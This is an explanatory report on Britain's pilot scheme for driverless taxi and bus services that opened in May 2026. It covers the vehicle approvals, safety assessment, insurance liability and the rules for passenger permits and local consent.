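# Britain's pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses

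## What opened in May 2026 and how Britain got there

Britain's self-driving vehicle pilot scheme lets companies carry passengers on public roads in taxis and buses driven by software, without a safety driver, a person who watches the road and is ready to take control at once. The Department for Transport opened the scheme to applications on 22 May 2026. It is meant to last until the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is fully in force, which the government plans for the second half of 2027. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) calls the scheme the first lawful route to fully driverless commercial operation on roads in Great Britain.

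### What the department announced

On 22 May 2026, ministers invited operators to apply to run taxi-like, private-hire-like and bus-like self-driving services (UK government, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). People can hail a taxi in the street but must book a private hire vehicle, such as an Uber, in advance. Officials expect most of the new services to follow the private hire model, with bookings through an app.

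The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), guidance published on 31 March, sets out the terms for applicants. A company may apply alone or with others. For example, one company could supply the automated driving system (the hardware and software that together can do the whole task of driving for a sustained time) while another looks after the cars and passengers. The department expects applicants to talk at length with officials before they apply. The application must describe the organisations involved, the service and its area, each make and model of vehicle, any remote operations, and the operational design domain, which is the places and conditions in which the system is designed to drive.

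A successful applicant receives up to three approvals. A vehicle special order allows the vehicle on the road even though it breaks certain rules, such as the one against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. Listing is the Transport Secretary's formal recognition that the vehicle can safely and lawfully drive itself in at least some circumstances. The automated passenger services permit (passenger permit) covers the service and exempts it from ordinary taxi, private hire and bus licensing. A company that carries only freight does not need the permit. The special order is at the Transport Secretary's discretion, so no applicant has a right to approval.

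Ministers said that passengers "could" book journeys "later this year" through operators including Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software. Simon Lightwood, the roads and buses minister, spoke of passengers experiencing self-driving travel first-hand. The companies quoted in the same release described different plans. Uber looked forward to "autonomous rides this year" in London, and Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, hoped to become part of London's transport network "soon". Wayve's representative promised a "supervised passenger service".

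In a supervised service, a safety driver sits at the wheel and stays legally responsible, so the service can run on ordinary private hire licences. The one company that ministers named as a likely operator in 2026 was therefore describing a service that did not need the new scheme. The Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) showed that a driver sat ready to intervene when Wayve and Uber's London rides began in September. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that the cars were running as private hire vehicles and that the driverless permit route was unused.

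### Which parts of the United Kingdom the scheme covers

According to the UK government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), this application route covers taxi-like and private-hire-like services in England only, and bus-like services in England, Scotland and Wales. The May announcement's description of operators running cars "across Great Britain" is therefore too broad for taxi-like services.

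The split comes from section 90 of the 2024 Act. Taxi and private hire services are a devolved matter, so the Scottish and Welsh Ministers grant permits for the driverless equivalents in their own nations. The Transport Secretary keeps the power throughout Great Britain for services using vehicles that would count as public service vehicles, broadly buses and coaches. A company that wanted to run robotaxis in Glasgow or Cardiff would therefore have to seek a permit from the devolved government, under procedures that the department's guidance does not cover, but it could apply to run a driverless shuttle bus there through the route that opened in May. The vehicle approvals, special orders and listing, apply on roads throughout Great Britain.

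Northern Ireland is outside the scheme. Jones Day gives the reason: it has its own highway code and its own road-safety legislation.

### Trials and pilots

Self-driving cars had been a familiar sight on some British streets for years before May 2026, all as part of trials. Officials distinguish a "trial" from a "pilot", but the press often does not.

Under the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), a trial needs a roadworthy vehicle, suitable insurance and a safety driver who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The trial itself needs no permit, but an organiser who wants to carry passengers must hold the ordinary taxi, private hire or bus licence. The safety driver is responsible for the vehicle as any other driver would be, so officials do not regard a vehicle on trial as self-driving, however well the software performs.

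In a pilot, no one controls the vehicle or monitors it in order to intervene immediately. Control centre staff may help only by advising the automated driving system. Because no human driver can take over, government agencies assess the system, the company that operates it and the passenger service before the first journey.

An empty driver's seat does not reliably show whether a vehicle is on trial or part of the pilot scheme. Under the 2023 code, a safety driver may work from outside the vehicle if they have a full view of the road ahead and can take over at any time. A car supervised this way is on trial, even with nobody in it. A pilot vehicle could carry an attendant to help passengers, as long as the attendant had no part in the driving. The Department for Transport revised the code again on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, according to the update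 history of its *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

The 2024 Act allows permits for a wider range of vehicles than the pilot scheme accepts. Under section 82, a passenger permit may cover a vehicle that can travel autonomously or one "being used for a trial" to develop such vehicles. Officials therefore told local authorities that some permitted services would have safety drivers. In its guidance for applicants, however, the department excluded from the pilot any vehicle that needs a safety driver while the self-driving system is engaged.

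### Who does what

The Department for Transport sets the rules. The Transport Secretary, who heads the department, formally grants the approvals, although agencies do most of the work. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), the government's specialist unit for this technology, is the first point of contact for trials and joins the early talks with pilot applicants. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the department's approval body for new vehicles, assesses whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and issues the special order. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already polices lorry and bus operators, handles passenger permits and enforces their conditions.

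Some permits need the consent of a local body. Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, licenses its taxis and private hire vehicles and controls its bus network, so a permit for a service resembling any of these in London needs TfL's consent. Elsewhere in England, the local licensing authority has the same power over taxi-like services. TfL has no comparable power over trials. The Transport Committee of the London Assembly, the capital's elected scrutiny body, wrote in *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) that central government "gives permission" for testing and that TfL has no say in it. The phrase "gives permission" makes the process sound more formal than the code does, since an organiser who complies with the law needs no trial permit from anybody.

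### From the first trials to the 2024 Act

Trials began in January 2015, and the department published its first code of practice for them that July. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 dealt mainly with insurance, making the insurer liable if a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. To establish which vehicles the rule covers, the Act required the Transport Secretary to keep a list of those that can safely drive themselves in at least some situations. The law firm DAC Beachcroft noted in June 2026 that the list was still empty.

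Ministers had expected to move much faster. On 6 February 2019 they announced a stronger trialling code, under which organisers should carry out risk assessments and publish safety information and performance reports. They also promised a process for "advanced trials" that might not fit existing law. The UK government's *Government moves forward on advanced trials for self-driving vehicles* (2019) said the government was on track to have fully self-driving vehicles on UK roads by 2021. No vehicle was on the list by the end of that year.

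Britain lacked a body of law for driverless vehicles. The Law Commission for England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended one after a four-year joint review. The government introduced its bill on 8 November 2023, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, and it became the Automated Vehicles Act on 20 May 2024.

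The 2024 Act divides the responsibilities of a human driver among different parties. An "authorised self-driving entity", probably the developer or manufacturer, will be responsible for how the vehicle drives. Where nobody sits in the driving seat, a licensed operator will have to detect and deal with problems during the journey. Part 5 adds the passenger permit, whose holder is responsible for the service to passengers.

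Most of this system could not start at once because it needs detailed regulations. Section 2 also bars the Transport Secretary from authorising any vehicle under the Act until a "statement of safety principles" has taken effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first such statement. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

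### Bringing the pilots forward

On 10 June 2025 the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, confirmed in the UK government's *Driving innovation* (2025) that small-scale passenger pilots would start in spring 2026, a year earlier than planned. The industry had been pressing for a quicker regime, and Oxa, a British self-driving company, said it had argued for one since 2024.

The shortcut combines parts of three Acts. The passenger permit comes from Part 5 of the 2024 Act, which can operate without the rest of that Act. The neglected list from the 2018 Act takes the place of the authorisation system, which is not ready yet. The special order comes from the Road Traffic Act 1988. During the pilot, the permit holder and its partners also take on duties, such as updating software and responding to problems, that the 2024 Act will later assign to the developer and the licensed operator.

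Alexander (2025) told Parliament in July that the special permit was needed because existing taxi, private hire and bus law is complex to apply to services without a driver. Companies can still use the older licensing routes for now, though officials warn that they may find them "difficult and cumbersome".

She opened a consultation on the permit rules the same day, 21 July 2025, and it ran until 28 September. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) records 169 responses. Individuals sent 84 of them and local authorities 25. The self-driving industry, existing taxi and bus operators, and insurers sent nine each, and trade unions two. The questions were largely about procedure, such as how long a permit should last, how to renew or withdraw one, and who may see the data. Respondents backed a maximum permit length of five years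 by 71 to 49, with 16 unsure, but they were few and self-selected, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

The department published its guidance for applicants and local authorities on 31 March 2026, before the regulations behind it were final. Companies could start preparing early, but they had to work from a provisional text. For example, part of the safety assessment relied on a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems that neither the UN body nor the British government had yet adopted.

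In a written statement on 23 April, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government was laying the regulations and publishing its consultation response that day. The consultation had led to one change in the regulations, which lets emergency responders receive a wider range of information about permitted services. The UK Parliament's record of the *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* shows that they went through under the negative procedure, which means they would become law without a vote unless either House objected. They came into force on 15 May, together with most of Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and applications opened a week later. The House of Lords committee that examines such measures drew the regulations to the special attention of the House some days after they came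 into force. The government did not bring into force section 84 of the Act, which provides for civil penalties against permit holders who break their conditions, but DVSA can still suspend or withdraw a permit.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. On 17 June 2026 ministers published a draft of the safety principles for comment until 9 September, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). If the Act is fully in force in the second half of 2027 as planned, authorisation will replace listing, and officials expect the passenger permit to become compulsory for every passenger service with nobody in the driving seat. Earlier delays give some reason to treat that date with caution. The government missed its 2021 target, and although ministers had said people might be able to book driverless rides from spring 2026, by the end of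 that spring the government had only invited applications.

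## How a vehicle is cleared to drive with nobody at the wheel

The early talks with the VCA, DVSA and CCAV cover the vehicle, the company's commercial plans and the people it has consulted. When the application arrives, officials check that it is complete and may ask to see the system drive. The Department for Transport uses this preliminary check to decide whether the company has shown enough ability to justify a full assessment.

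### Approval and registration

Vehicles generally need registration before they can use public roads, and registration normally requires a certificate that the vehicle meets technical rules. Carmakers usually obtain type approval, which covers a whole model, while individual vehicle approval covers a single vehicle. A company that fits sensors and computers to another maker's car may be able to use multi-stage approval, which builds on the base car's existing certificate. A company can register a prototype without any of these approvals, but only for restricted purposes.

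Legislators wrote the approval rules for vehicles with a human driver, so the department thinks vehicles designed only for self-driving, such as a pod with no driver's seat or steering wheel, are unlikely to gain approval yet. The first pilot cars will probably still have steering wheels.

Changes to international rules may reduce this obstacle. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes common technical rules for vehicles, amended about 90 regulations. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the amendments clarify how those regulations apply to self-driving vehicles, including ones without driver controls. The department's advice predates the amendments, and Britain would still have to adapt its own approval rules.

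The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) can record a pilot car only as an ordinary car until the Transport Secretary has listed it. After that, the DVLA can mark it as self-driving, and the registered keeper has to report the change.

### The special order

An approved, registered car still cannot lawfully wait at a red light with nobody in charge of it. Regulation 107 of *The Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986* forbids anyone to leave a motor vehicle on a road without a licensed driver in attendance, unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. Ambulances, fire engines and police vehicles may keep their engines running, and so may safely placed vehicles whose engines power machinery. A driverless taxi fits neither exception, and its software does not count as a licensed driver, however well it drives.

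Section 44 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 lets the Transport Secretary waive vehicle construction and lighting rules through a vehicle special order. These orders predate the pilot scheme, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* explains that the agency also issues them for trials of vehicles that break those rules. Applicants must name each rule they cannot meet, explain why, and describe what they will do instead to keep the vehicle safe.

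In return for waiving regulation 107, a short rule about unattended vehicles, the department expects the applicant to satisfy a full set of requirements for the vehicle, the safety case, the company's management of safety and the operation of the service. The safety assessment for the whole pilot therefore takes place through the application for this waiver.

The order lists each vehicle by its identification or registration number and sets conditions written for that deployment. One condition requires the company to tell the VCA before it makes certain changes to hardware or software. The agency decides case by case which changes count, which is difficult because developers may want to update driving software often. A company that breaks a condition can lose the order.

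### Listing

If the assessment succeeds, officials also recommend the vehicle for listing. Section 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* sets two tests. The Transport Secretary must believe that the vehicle can safely drive itself in at least some circumstances, and doing so must be legal somewhere on British roads. An empty car could hardly pass the second test without an exemption from regulation 107, so the department handles the order and the listing together.

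Under the Act, a vehicle is driving itself when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Control room staff may still watch, as long as safety does not depend on it. The words "at least some circumstances" mean that listing does not certify a car for every road or all weather. The conditions of the special order and the system's operational design domain limit where and in what weather it can drive.

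The public list will name only models or variants, according to the government page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022). The DVLA's records are meant to show whether a particular car counts as self-driving. Listing makes a vehicle eligible for the DVSA's passenger permit and brings it under a special insurance rule.

### The safety standard

The department's central requirement is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

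Unreasonable risk can come from a malfunction, such as a failed sensor or a crashed computer. It can also come from an "insufficiency in the intended functionality", where every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. For example, a camera might work perfectly while the software fails to recognise a person lying in the road. Applicants can draw on two international standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 (misprinted in the guidance as 21488) for insufficiencies. By using the word "unreasonable", the department accepts that some risk will remain, but it gives no figure for how much.

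The comparison with a competent and careful human driver looks more concrete. It is also demanding, because ordinary crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A system that only matched the average crash rate could therefore fall short. However, nobody has settled how to measure how safely a competent and careful driver drives.

Two American organisations that often want different things from regulators identified this gap in February 2026. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) for views on a United Nations text that uses the same benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and self-driving developers, replied that the benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria", because the text does not define the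 human baseline or explain how to prove that a system equals it. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) accepted the comparison as a general concept but called it insufficient without objective criteria.

The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree on the remedy. The Alliance would rely for now on the "absence of unreasonable risk", a standard that also has no numerical threshold. Consumer Reports wants enforceable standards and an independent check on companies' claims.

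On 31 May 2026, British officials proposed wording for international guidance that would let each manufacturer choose how to determine and apply the "competent and careful" benchmark. The manufacturer would explain its method, taking national differences into account. It could compare its system with a reference driver or assess how the system behaves. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the proposal in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under a related proposal on the site, no single approach would be presumed better.

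In practice, the company would therefore choose its own safety benchmark, subject to the VCA's approval. One applicant might compare its software with a simulated attentive driver in the same near misses. Another might compare its injury crashes per million miles with the rate for a selected group of human drivers. Both might satisfy the VCA, but the public would have no way to tell which system was safer. The forum may adopt the international guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so companies applying in 2026 have had only drafts to work from.

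### The safety case and the safety management system

A safety case is the company's written argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe. The company must use it to persuade assessors that the system meets the requirements and poses no unreasonable risk to people in the vehicle or anyone else on the road. Under the United Nations text, the safety case describes the system, explains how the design deals with hazards, and sets out a chain of claims, arguments and evidence.

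A company claiming that its taxi gives way to people on zebra crossings would describe how the system detects people, argue that its tests represent the crossings on its routes, and attach the results, including those from dark evenings and crossings half hidden by a parked van.

Deciding when the evidence is enough is harder. The company has to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the Alliance complained that manufacturers face an "infinite test space" without a benchmark for how many scenarios suffice. A pilot reduces the problem because a company that wants to serve a few districts has fewer kinds of junction to account for than one that wants to serve the whole country, but people can still behave unexpectedly on any street.

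The safety management system is the set of policies and procedures the company uses to find risks, decide who deals with them and monitor safety after launch. Gardner (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths, says it covers the entire life of the driving system. Draft guidance summarised on GlobalAutoRegs would have officials check for a safety policy, a clear structure of responsibility, qualified people in jobs that affect safety, and plans for training them. In Britain the company must maintain the safety management system for as long as the pilot lasts.

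The Alliance doubts that such rules achieve much alone. It argues that regulating a company's internal processes does not set a minimum level of safety and depends heavily on the judgement of the people involved. This is a fair point, because a company can document its processes well and still build a system that drives badly. Consumer Reports sees more value in requiring both documents, since software changes and an argument written for one version can go out of date. Good procedures should at least catch that, but they do not replace testing the car.

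### How the agencies check the claims

The VCA's assessment of the driving system begins with an audit of the company's processes. Assessors check whether staff follow them, whether the simulations are credible, and whether the company can produce reliable evidence from scenario-based tests, in which the system faces a defined situation such as a cyclist swerving around a pothole.

They then review the safety case and compare each claim with the evidence behind it. Confirmatory tests follow on real roads, on a track and in simulation. The department describes these as spot tests to validate what the company has submitted.

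Spot tests can expose a false claim, such as when the car fails to stop at a kind of crossing the company said it could handle. But serious crashes are so rare per mile that a few days of testing would probably include none, so the tests cannot establish how often the car will crash. The judgement therefore depends mostly on the company's own data.

Consumer Reports warned American regulators that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. Britain guards against that better than the American system does, since a government agency, the VCA, reviews the case before the vehicle carries anyone. It is unclear whether the VCA has the expertise to do so. According to the Alliance, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the United Nations text. The Alliance had an interest in saying this, because it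 was arguing against government approval before deployment in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. But no vehicle was on the British list by June 2026, so the VCA had no successful pilot assessment as evidence of its expertise.

Officials also assess the organisation that will run the vehicles. They read its policies on safety, training, maintenance and incidents, then visit before the service opens to see whether staff follow them. The operator must show it can detect a problem with the vehicle or its passengers during a journey. Its incident plan must explain how firefighters and police can get into the vehicle, stop it from driving off, and move it if it is damaged.

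If a listed method of assessment does not suit a vehicle, the applicant may propose another, but must explain why and show that the alternative is equivalent.

### The United Nations regulation

The department based much of this assessment on the draft regulation that went to the World Forum in March 2026. Some passages of the draft were still in square brackets, awaiting agreement, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

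The same reports help explain why the British requirements contain so few numbers. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the text relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Fixed tests would be clearer, but a developer could tune its software to pass them, and no practical set could cover everything that happens on a city street.

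The forum voted on the final text on 24 June 2026. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals took part and backed the text unanimously, CTV News reported. The same day, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added identical rules to a separate 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals.

Under the 1958 agreement, the vote was only one stage in adopting the regulation, though news reports called it adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the parties on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185. It will be considered adopted, and enter into force on the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The regulation was not in force in early December 2026. UN News had reported in June that it would take effect in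 about a month, but a forum official more accurately told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027.

The pilots do not have to wait for that date, because the VCA uses the text only to inform its own assessment. But the department warned applicants that its position on the regulation might change, so companies may have to revise evidence they prepared against the March draft.

Once the regulation is in force, a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved by one party to the 1958 agreement can sell it in the others without further checks. Driverless taxis in London would still have to meet the authorisation and licensing requirements of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 because, as Gardner points out, the international standard will operate within that Act.

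### Remote assistance

Control room staff may only advise. They could suggest a way around roadworks blocking a street, for example, but the system would still have to determine whether the manoeuvre was safe and carry it out.

The operator must prove the limit in documents and in a practical demonstration. It must also show how much support the vehicles will need, how quickly and reliably messages travel, where the signal is weak, and what a vehicle does if the connection drops. The department sets no maximum delay or ratio of staff to vehicles. Both would depend on the service, but without set figures, outsiders can't easily tell how much human help a "driverless" taxi may receive.

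The line between advice and control is also blurred. In its section on security, the department tells operators to consider whether each member of staff can give tactical advice about a vehicle's trajectory, override its safety systems or exert control over its functions. It says it may set extra requirements for anyone with a very high degree of influence over the vehicle. Officials evidently expect some remote roles to come close to driving, and will have to decide in each case whether the role counts as driving.

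For roles that affect safety, applicants should provide evidence of training, medical fitness and limits on working hours. They must also say where the remote staff will work.

### Cyber security

Officials look at the cyber security of both the vehicle and the control centre, because an attacker who broke into one car could endanger its passengers, and one who broke into a control centre might reach the whole fleet. They assess the vehicle against two existing United Nations regulations, No. 155 on cyber security and No. 156 on software updates. The operator assesses itself against the Cyber Assessment Framework of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, and submits supporting evidence. Officials may also ask for a diagram showing how information passes between the vehicles and the remote staff.

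DVSA also checks how the operator controls entry to its operations centre, whether it keeps electronic logs of who goes in, and how it would cope with a fire or a power cut. It asks how the operator guards against malicious employees, for instance through criminal record checks. The department asks for more detail from operators with larger fleets or with more control over their vehicles.

### Reporting incidents

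A company must keep providing evidence after launch, under conditions attached to the special order. The time limit for providing it starts when the company learns of an event.

| Event | First notice | Fuller report | Regular reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant occurrence | 24 hours | 30 days | Frequency set for each pilot |
| Cyber incident affecting a vehicle | 72 hours | 30 days | Frequency set for each pilot |
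| Cyber incident affecting the operator | 72 hours | 30 days | None specified |

Only some safety events need a notice within a day. The department will use a list in the United Nations regulation to decide which type of report each event requires, and will write its decisions into each order. The events will include collisions and traffic infractions. Consumer Reports describes the United Nations approach as using the most urgent notices for critical occurrences, short-term reports for both critical and significant events, and periodic reports for broader trends.

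The thresholds could require many reports of minor incidents. The Alliance objected that a test based on whether someone needed "medical attention" might cover a person who asked for a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a trivial bump could damage a sensor and leave a car needing a tow. Still, for a small pilot of a new technology, too many reports seem a lesser problem than too few.

Consumer Reports argued that a count of crashes means little unless readers also know how many miles the vehicles drove, and that it helps to know whether remote staff were advising the car at the time. The department says it may collect data on the scale of each deployment, its safety performance and the role of remote assistance, partly so that the public can scrutinise the regulators' approach. It has not promised to publish each company's figures, though its data-sharing agreements may allow public release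 where there is a public interest.

### Who pays after a crash

Someone injured by a human driver usually has to show that the driver was at fault. With no driver, the injured person might have to prove a defect in software they cannot examine. Under the 2018 Act, they don't have to, because the insurer is liable to both passengers and people outside the vehicle. The claimant still has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident.

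If a listed taxi turns across a cyclist, the insurer pays for the cyclist's injuries and the broken bicycle. If the cyclist had ridden through a red light, a court could reduce the award, weighing the cyclist's conduct against the taxi's behaviour as though the insurer had been at fault. If a faulty sensor was to blame, the insurer could settle the cyclist's claim and then recover its money from the sensor's manufacturer, provided the manufacturer would have been liable to the cyclist.

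The rule does not cover damage to the taxi or to goods it is carrying for payment, and it caps claims for other property at the level of compulsory motor insurance. An insurer may also refuse to pay an insured person who altered the software against the terms of the policy, or who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer would still compensate a bystander, but could then seek to recover the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allowed. Operators therefore have a financial reason to keep their software up to date.

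Before issuing a special order, officials check that the applicant's insurance policy covers this liability and specifies the type of service and the length of the pilot. This protection applies only to listed vehicles, so a person hurt by one of London's supervised cars would have to claim under the ordinary rules.

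## How the passenger permit works and who can refuse it

A listed car with a special order may drive itself on a public road, but without a passenger permit, a company that charges people to ride in it would still come under taxi, private hire or bus law. Under section 83 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Parliament passed it, a vehicle running a permitted service does not count "for any purpose" as a taxi, a private hire vehicle or a public service vehicle.

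The exemption applies only while the permit holder is providing the service in an area and a vehicle that the permit covers. Every permit must state its areas, its vehicles (or a description of them), its period and its conditions. If a permitted car picked up a paying passenger outside the permitted area, ordinary licensing law would apply, and the permit holder would probably be running an unlicensed private hire vehicle.

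Local licensing standards stop applying along with the national law, which is the main reason local bodies have a say beforehand. According to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025), consent is meant to ensure that someone considers local policy and standards for taxis, private hire and franchised buses.

### Whether a service with a safety driver can have a permit

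The Act allows ministers to permit trials with a safety driver, but the pilot scheme accepts only services without one. The Act does not require ministers to invite every application they could lawfully grant. Officials described the Act's wider power to councils and the narrower scheme to companies, so the two accounts do not conflict.

In its advice to applicants, the Department for Transport still requires safety drivers on taxi-like services to hold a taxi or private hire driver's licence. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026) lists the same requirement as applying during the pilot period, when there should be no safety drivers. Officials probably wrote the requirement with the wider power in mind. The inconsistency makes little practical difference, because a company with a safety driver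 can use an ordinary private hire licence, as Wayve and Uber did in London.

### What an applicant must prove

The VCA judges the car's driving, and DVSA judges the company and its service. The Act gives DVSA almost no test to apply. It requires ministers to consider whether a permit would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, but it does not list qualifications for permit holders. The department set out the qualifications in guidance, which it can rewrite without returning to Parliament.

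An applicant must be of good repute. Officials may consider criminal convictions, the company's experience of running passenger services in Britain or elsewhere, and any earlier licence that a regulator restricted, suspended or withdrew. A robotaxi company's record abroad can therefore count for or against it.

The applicant also needs enough money to run the service properly and meet its obligations for as long as the permit lasts. It can show this with full accounts, a certified bank statement or a financial guarantee. The department sets no minimum sum.

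To show competence, the company submits an operational plan. The plan covers the service area and any fixed routes, where the company will maintain and park its vehicles, any planning permission those sites need, and what happens to customers when the service cannot run. It must also show that the company can improve local transport and fit in with existing transport.

A separate safety plan covers the risks of carrying passengers rather than driving. For instance, the company has to explain how people would get out in an emergency, who would talk to them, and what staff would do about someone disrupting the journey. An incident plan must name a person responsible for checking and signing off reports, and each report should cover what happened, the causes and the lessons.

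A permit holder can contract out the booking system, cleaning or customer support, but stays responsible for all of it. Changing a contractor may require a change to the permit.

DVSA reads the documents, visits the company's sites and inspects the vehicles before the service opens. It can do this while the VCA is still assessing the driving system. Applicants pay nothing during the pilot. The government intends to charge fees once the whole Act is in force, and has considered basing them on the number of vehicles and the length of the permit.

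### Which services need local consent

Whether a service needs consent depends on which licence it would require if a person were driving. A vehicle that carries fewer than nine passengers for a single fare usually resembles a taxi or private hire vehicle, with exceptions such as wedding and funeral cars. A larger vehicle, or one whose passengers pay separate fares, usually resembles a bus or coach.

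For a taxi-like service, DVSA needs the consent of every licensing authority in whose area the service may run. England had 263 of these authorities in April 2024, according to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. Most are district or unitary councils, but a single authority, TfL, covers Greater London. The government has promised to consult on moving taxi licensing to larger transport authorities, and the power of consent would move with it.

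Under section 90, a service is "provided in" an area if and only if it carries passengers there. On that wording, a car taking someone between two London suburbs by a road that passes through Surrey would also need the Surrey district's consent, even if nobody got in or out there. An empty car driving to a depot in that district would not need it.

Bus-like services need consent only if they are "local services" and run where buses are franchised, meaning a public body controls the network and decides who runs the routes. A local service charges separate fares and lets passengers get off within 15 miles of where they boarded, measured in a straight line. A long-distance coach with no stops that close together could therefore run into London without TfL's consent. The definition also excludes some other services, including excursions, school buses and rail replacement buses.

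In March 2026 the Department for Transport named TfL and Transport for Greater Manchester as the only franchising bodies. It warned applicants not to treat that list as definitive, since other authorities could gain franchising powers and their consent would then be needed too. The Act has similar rules for Scottish areas with a franchising framework. When Parliament passed the Act in 2024, section 86 named no equivalent body in Wales.

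These definitions leave some room for argument. Outside a franchised area, a company might sell individual seats in a small car, present the service as bus-like and so avoid needing any council's consent. The department says it will decide each case by asking which licensing route would best suit a human-driven version of the service.

### Six weeks to say yes or no

DVSA sends the formal request once it is content for the application to proceed. The authority then has six weeks to respond, counting the day of the request as the first day.

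| What the authority does within six weeks | Legal result |
|---|---|
| Consents | DVSA may grant the permit but does not have to |
| Refuses and gives written reasons | DVSA cannot grant the permit |
| Refuses without written reasons | The authority counts as having consented |
| Does not answer | The authority counts as having consented |

An authority cannot attach conditions to its consent. If a council would accept driverless cars only if they stayed away from the station forecourt in the rush hour, it has to persuade the company to write that into the application before DVSA asks for consent. The UK government encourages early talks for this reason, and they have no time limit. But neither side is legally required to hold them, and once the six weeks begin, the authority must decide on the application as it stands.

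The Act sets no criteria for the decision. Officials suggest that authorities consider local transport plans, pick-up points, the number of vehicles, operating hours, and where cars will go between journeys, including whether they will drive empty. Authorities do not need to assess whether the vehicle drives safely, because the agencies do that. The Act does not expressly forbid authorities from refusing on safety grounds, but a company would have clear grounds to complain if a council rejected a car that the VCA had approved.

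If the authority refuses, the application ends, and the Act gives the company no specific right of appeal. The company could try the authority's own complaints or review procedure, or seek judicial review, the general route for challenging public bodies in court. A judge would normally consider whether the authority had acted lawfully, not whether it had made the best choice.

This local power is strong on paper but weaker for a council that lacks the staff to use it, because failing to reply counts as agreeing. In the Department for Transport's consultation, 12 of the 17 local authorities that answered a question about fees opposed a free application process, most often because they were worried about paying for their part of the work. Ministers kept applications free while they find out what the scheme costs to run. Future fees may not help councils with their costs, because the Act allows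 ministers to base fees on the national authority's costs but does not mention the councils'.

### Bodies with a voice but no veto

Before granting a permit, DVSA must consult any traffic authority or emergency service that it thinks the permit is likely to affect substantially. Traffic authorities are the bodies that manage roads, including local highway authorities and, for England's motorways and main trunk roads, National Highways. A London borough can only comment on a taxi-like service that stops on its streets, but TfL can block the service because it licenses London's private hire vehicles.

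The Department for Transport warns applicants that an unresolved objection could delay a permit, or lead DVSA to attach conditions to it or refuse it. For example, a fire service might ask for training on how to disable the vehicles, and DVSA could make that a condition. DVSA intends to organise consultation with the police consistently across the country, so that it has a national view of the implications before it grants any permit.

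### How long a permit lasts

The *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* limit a permit to five years, the same maximum as for a private hire operator's licence. The Law Commissions had recommended three years. Pilot permits will last around 12 to 18 months. Government policy sets this shorter period, not the regulations, so ministers could change it without new legislation. Officials chose it to give companies time to gather evidence and then apply for renewal under the full Act.

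A permit holder can apply for renewal from six months until two months before the permit expires. If the holder applies in that period but DVSA has not decided by the expiry date, the old permit continues until DVSA decides or until the permit reaches five years, whichever comes first.

This protection was less popular than most of the proposals, with 62 respondents in favour and 49 against. Some private hire operators and local authorities pointed out that ordinary taxi and private hire licences do not continue in this way. Others feared that a company could delay its renewal to keep an old permit in force. The Department for Transport replied that it could refuse to renew the permit, or take action against the existing one, if a company acted in bad faith.

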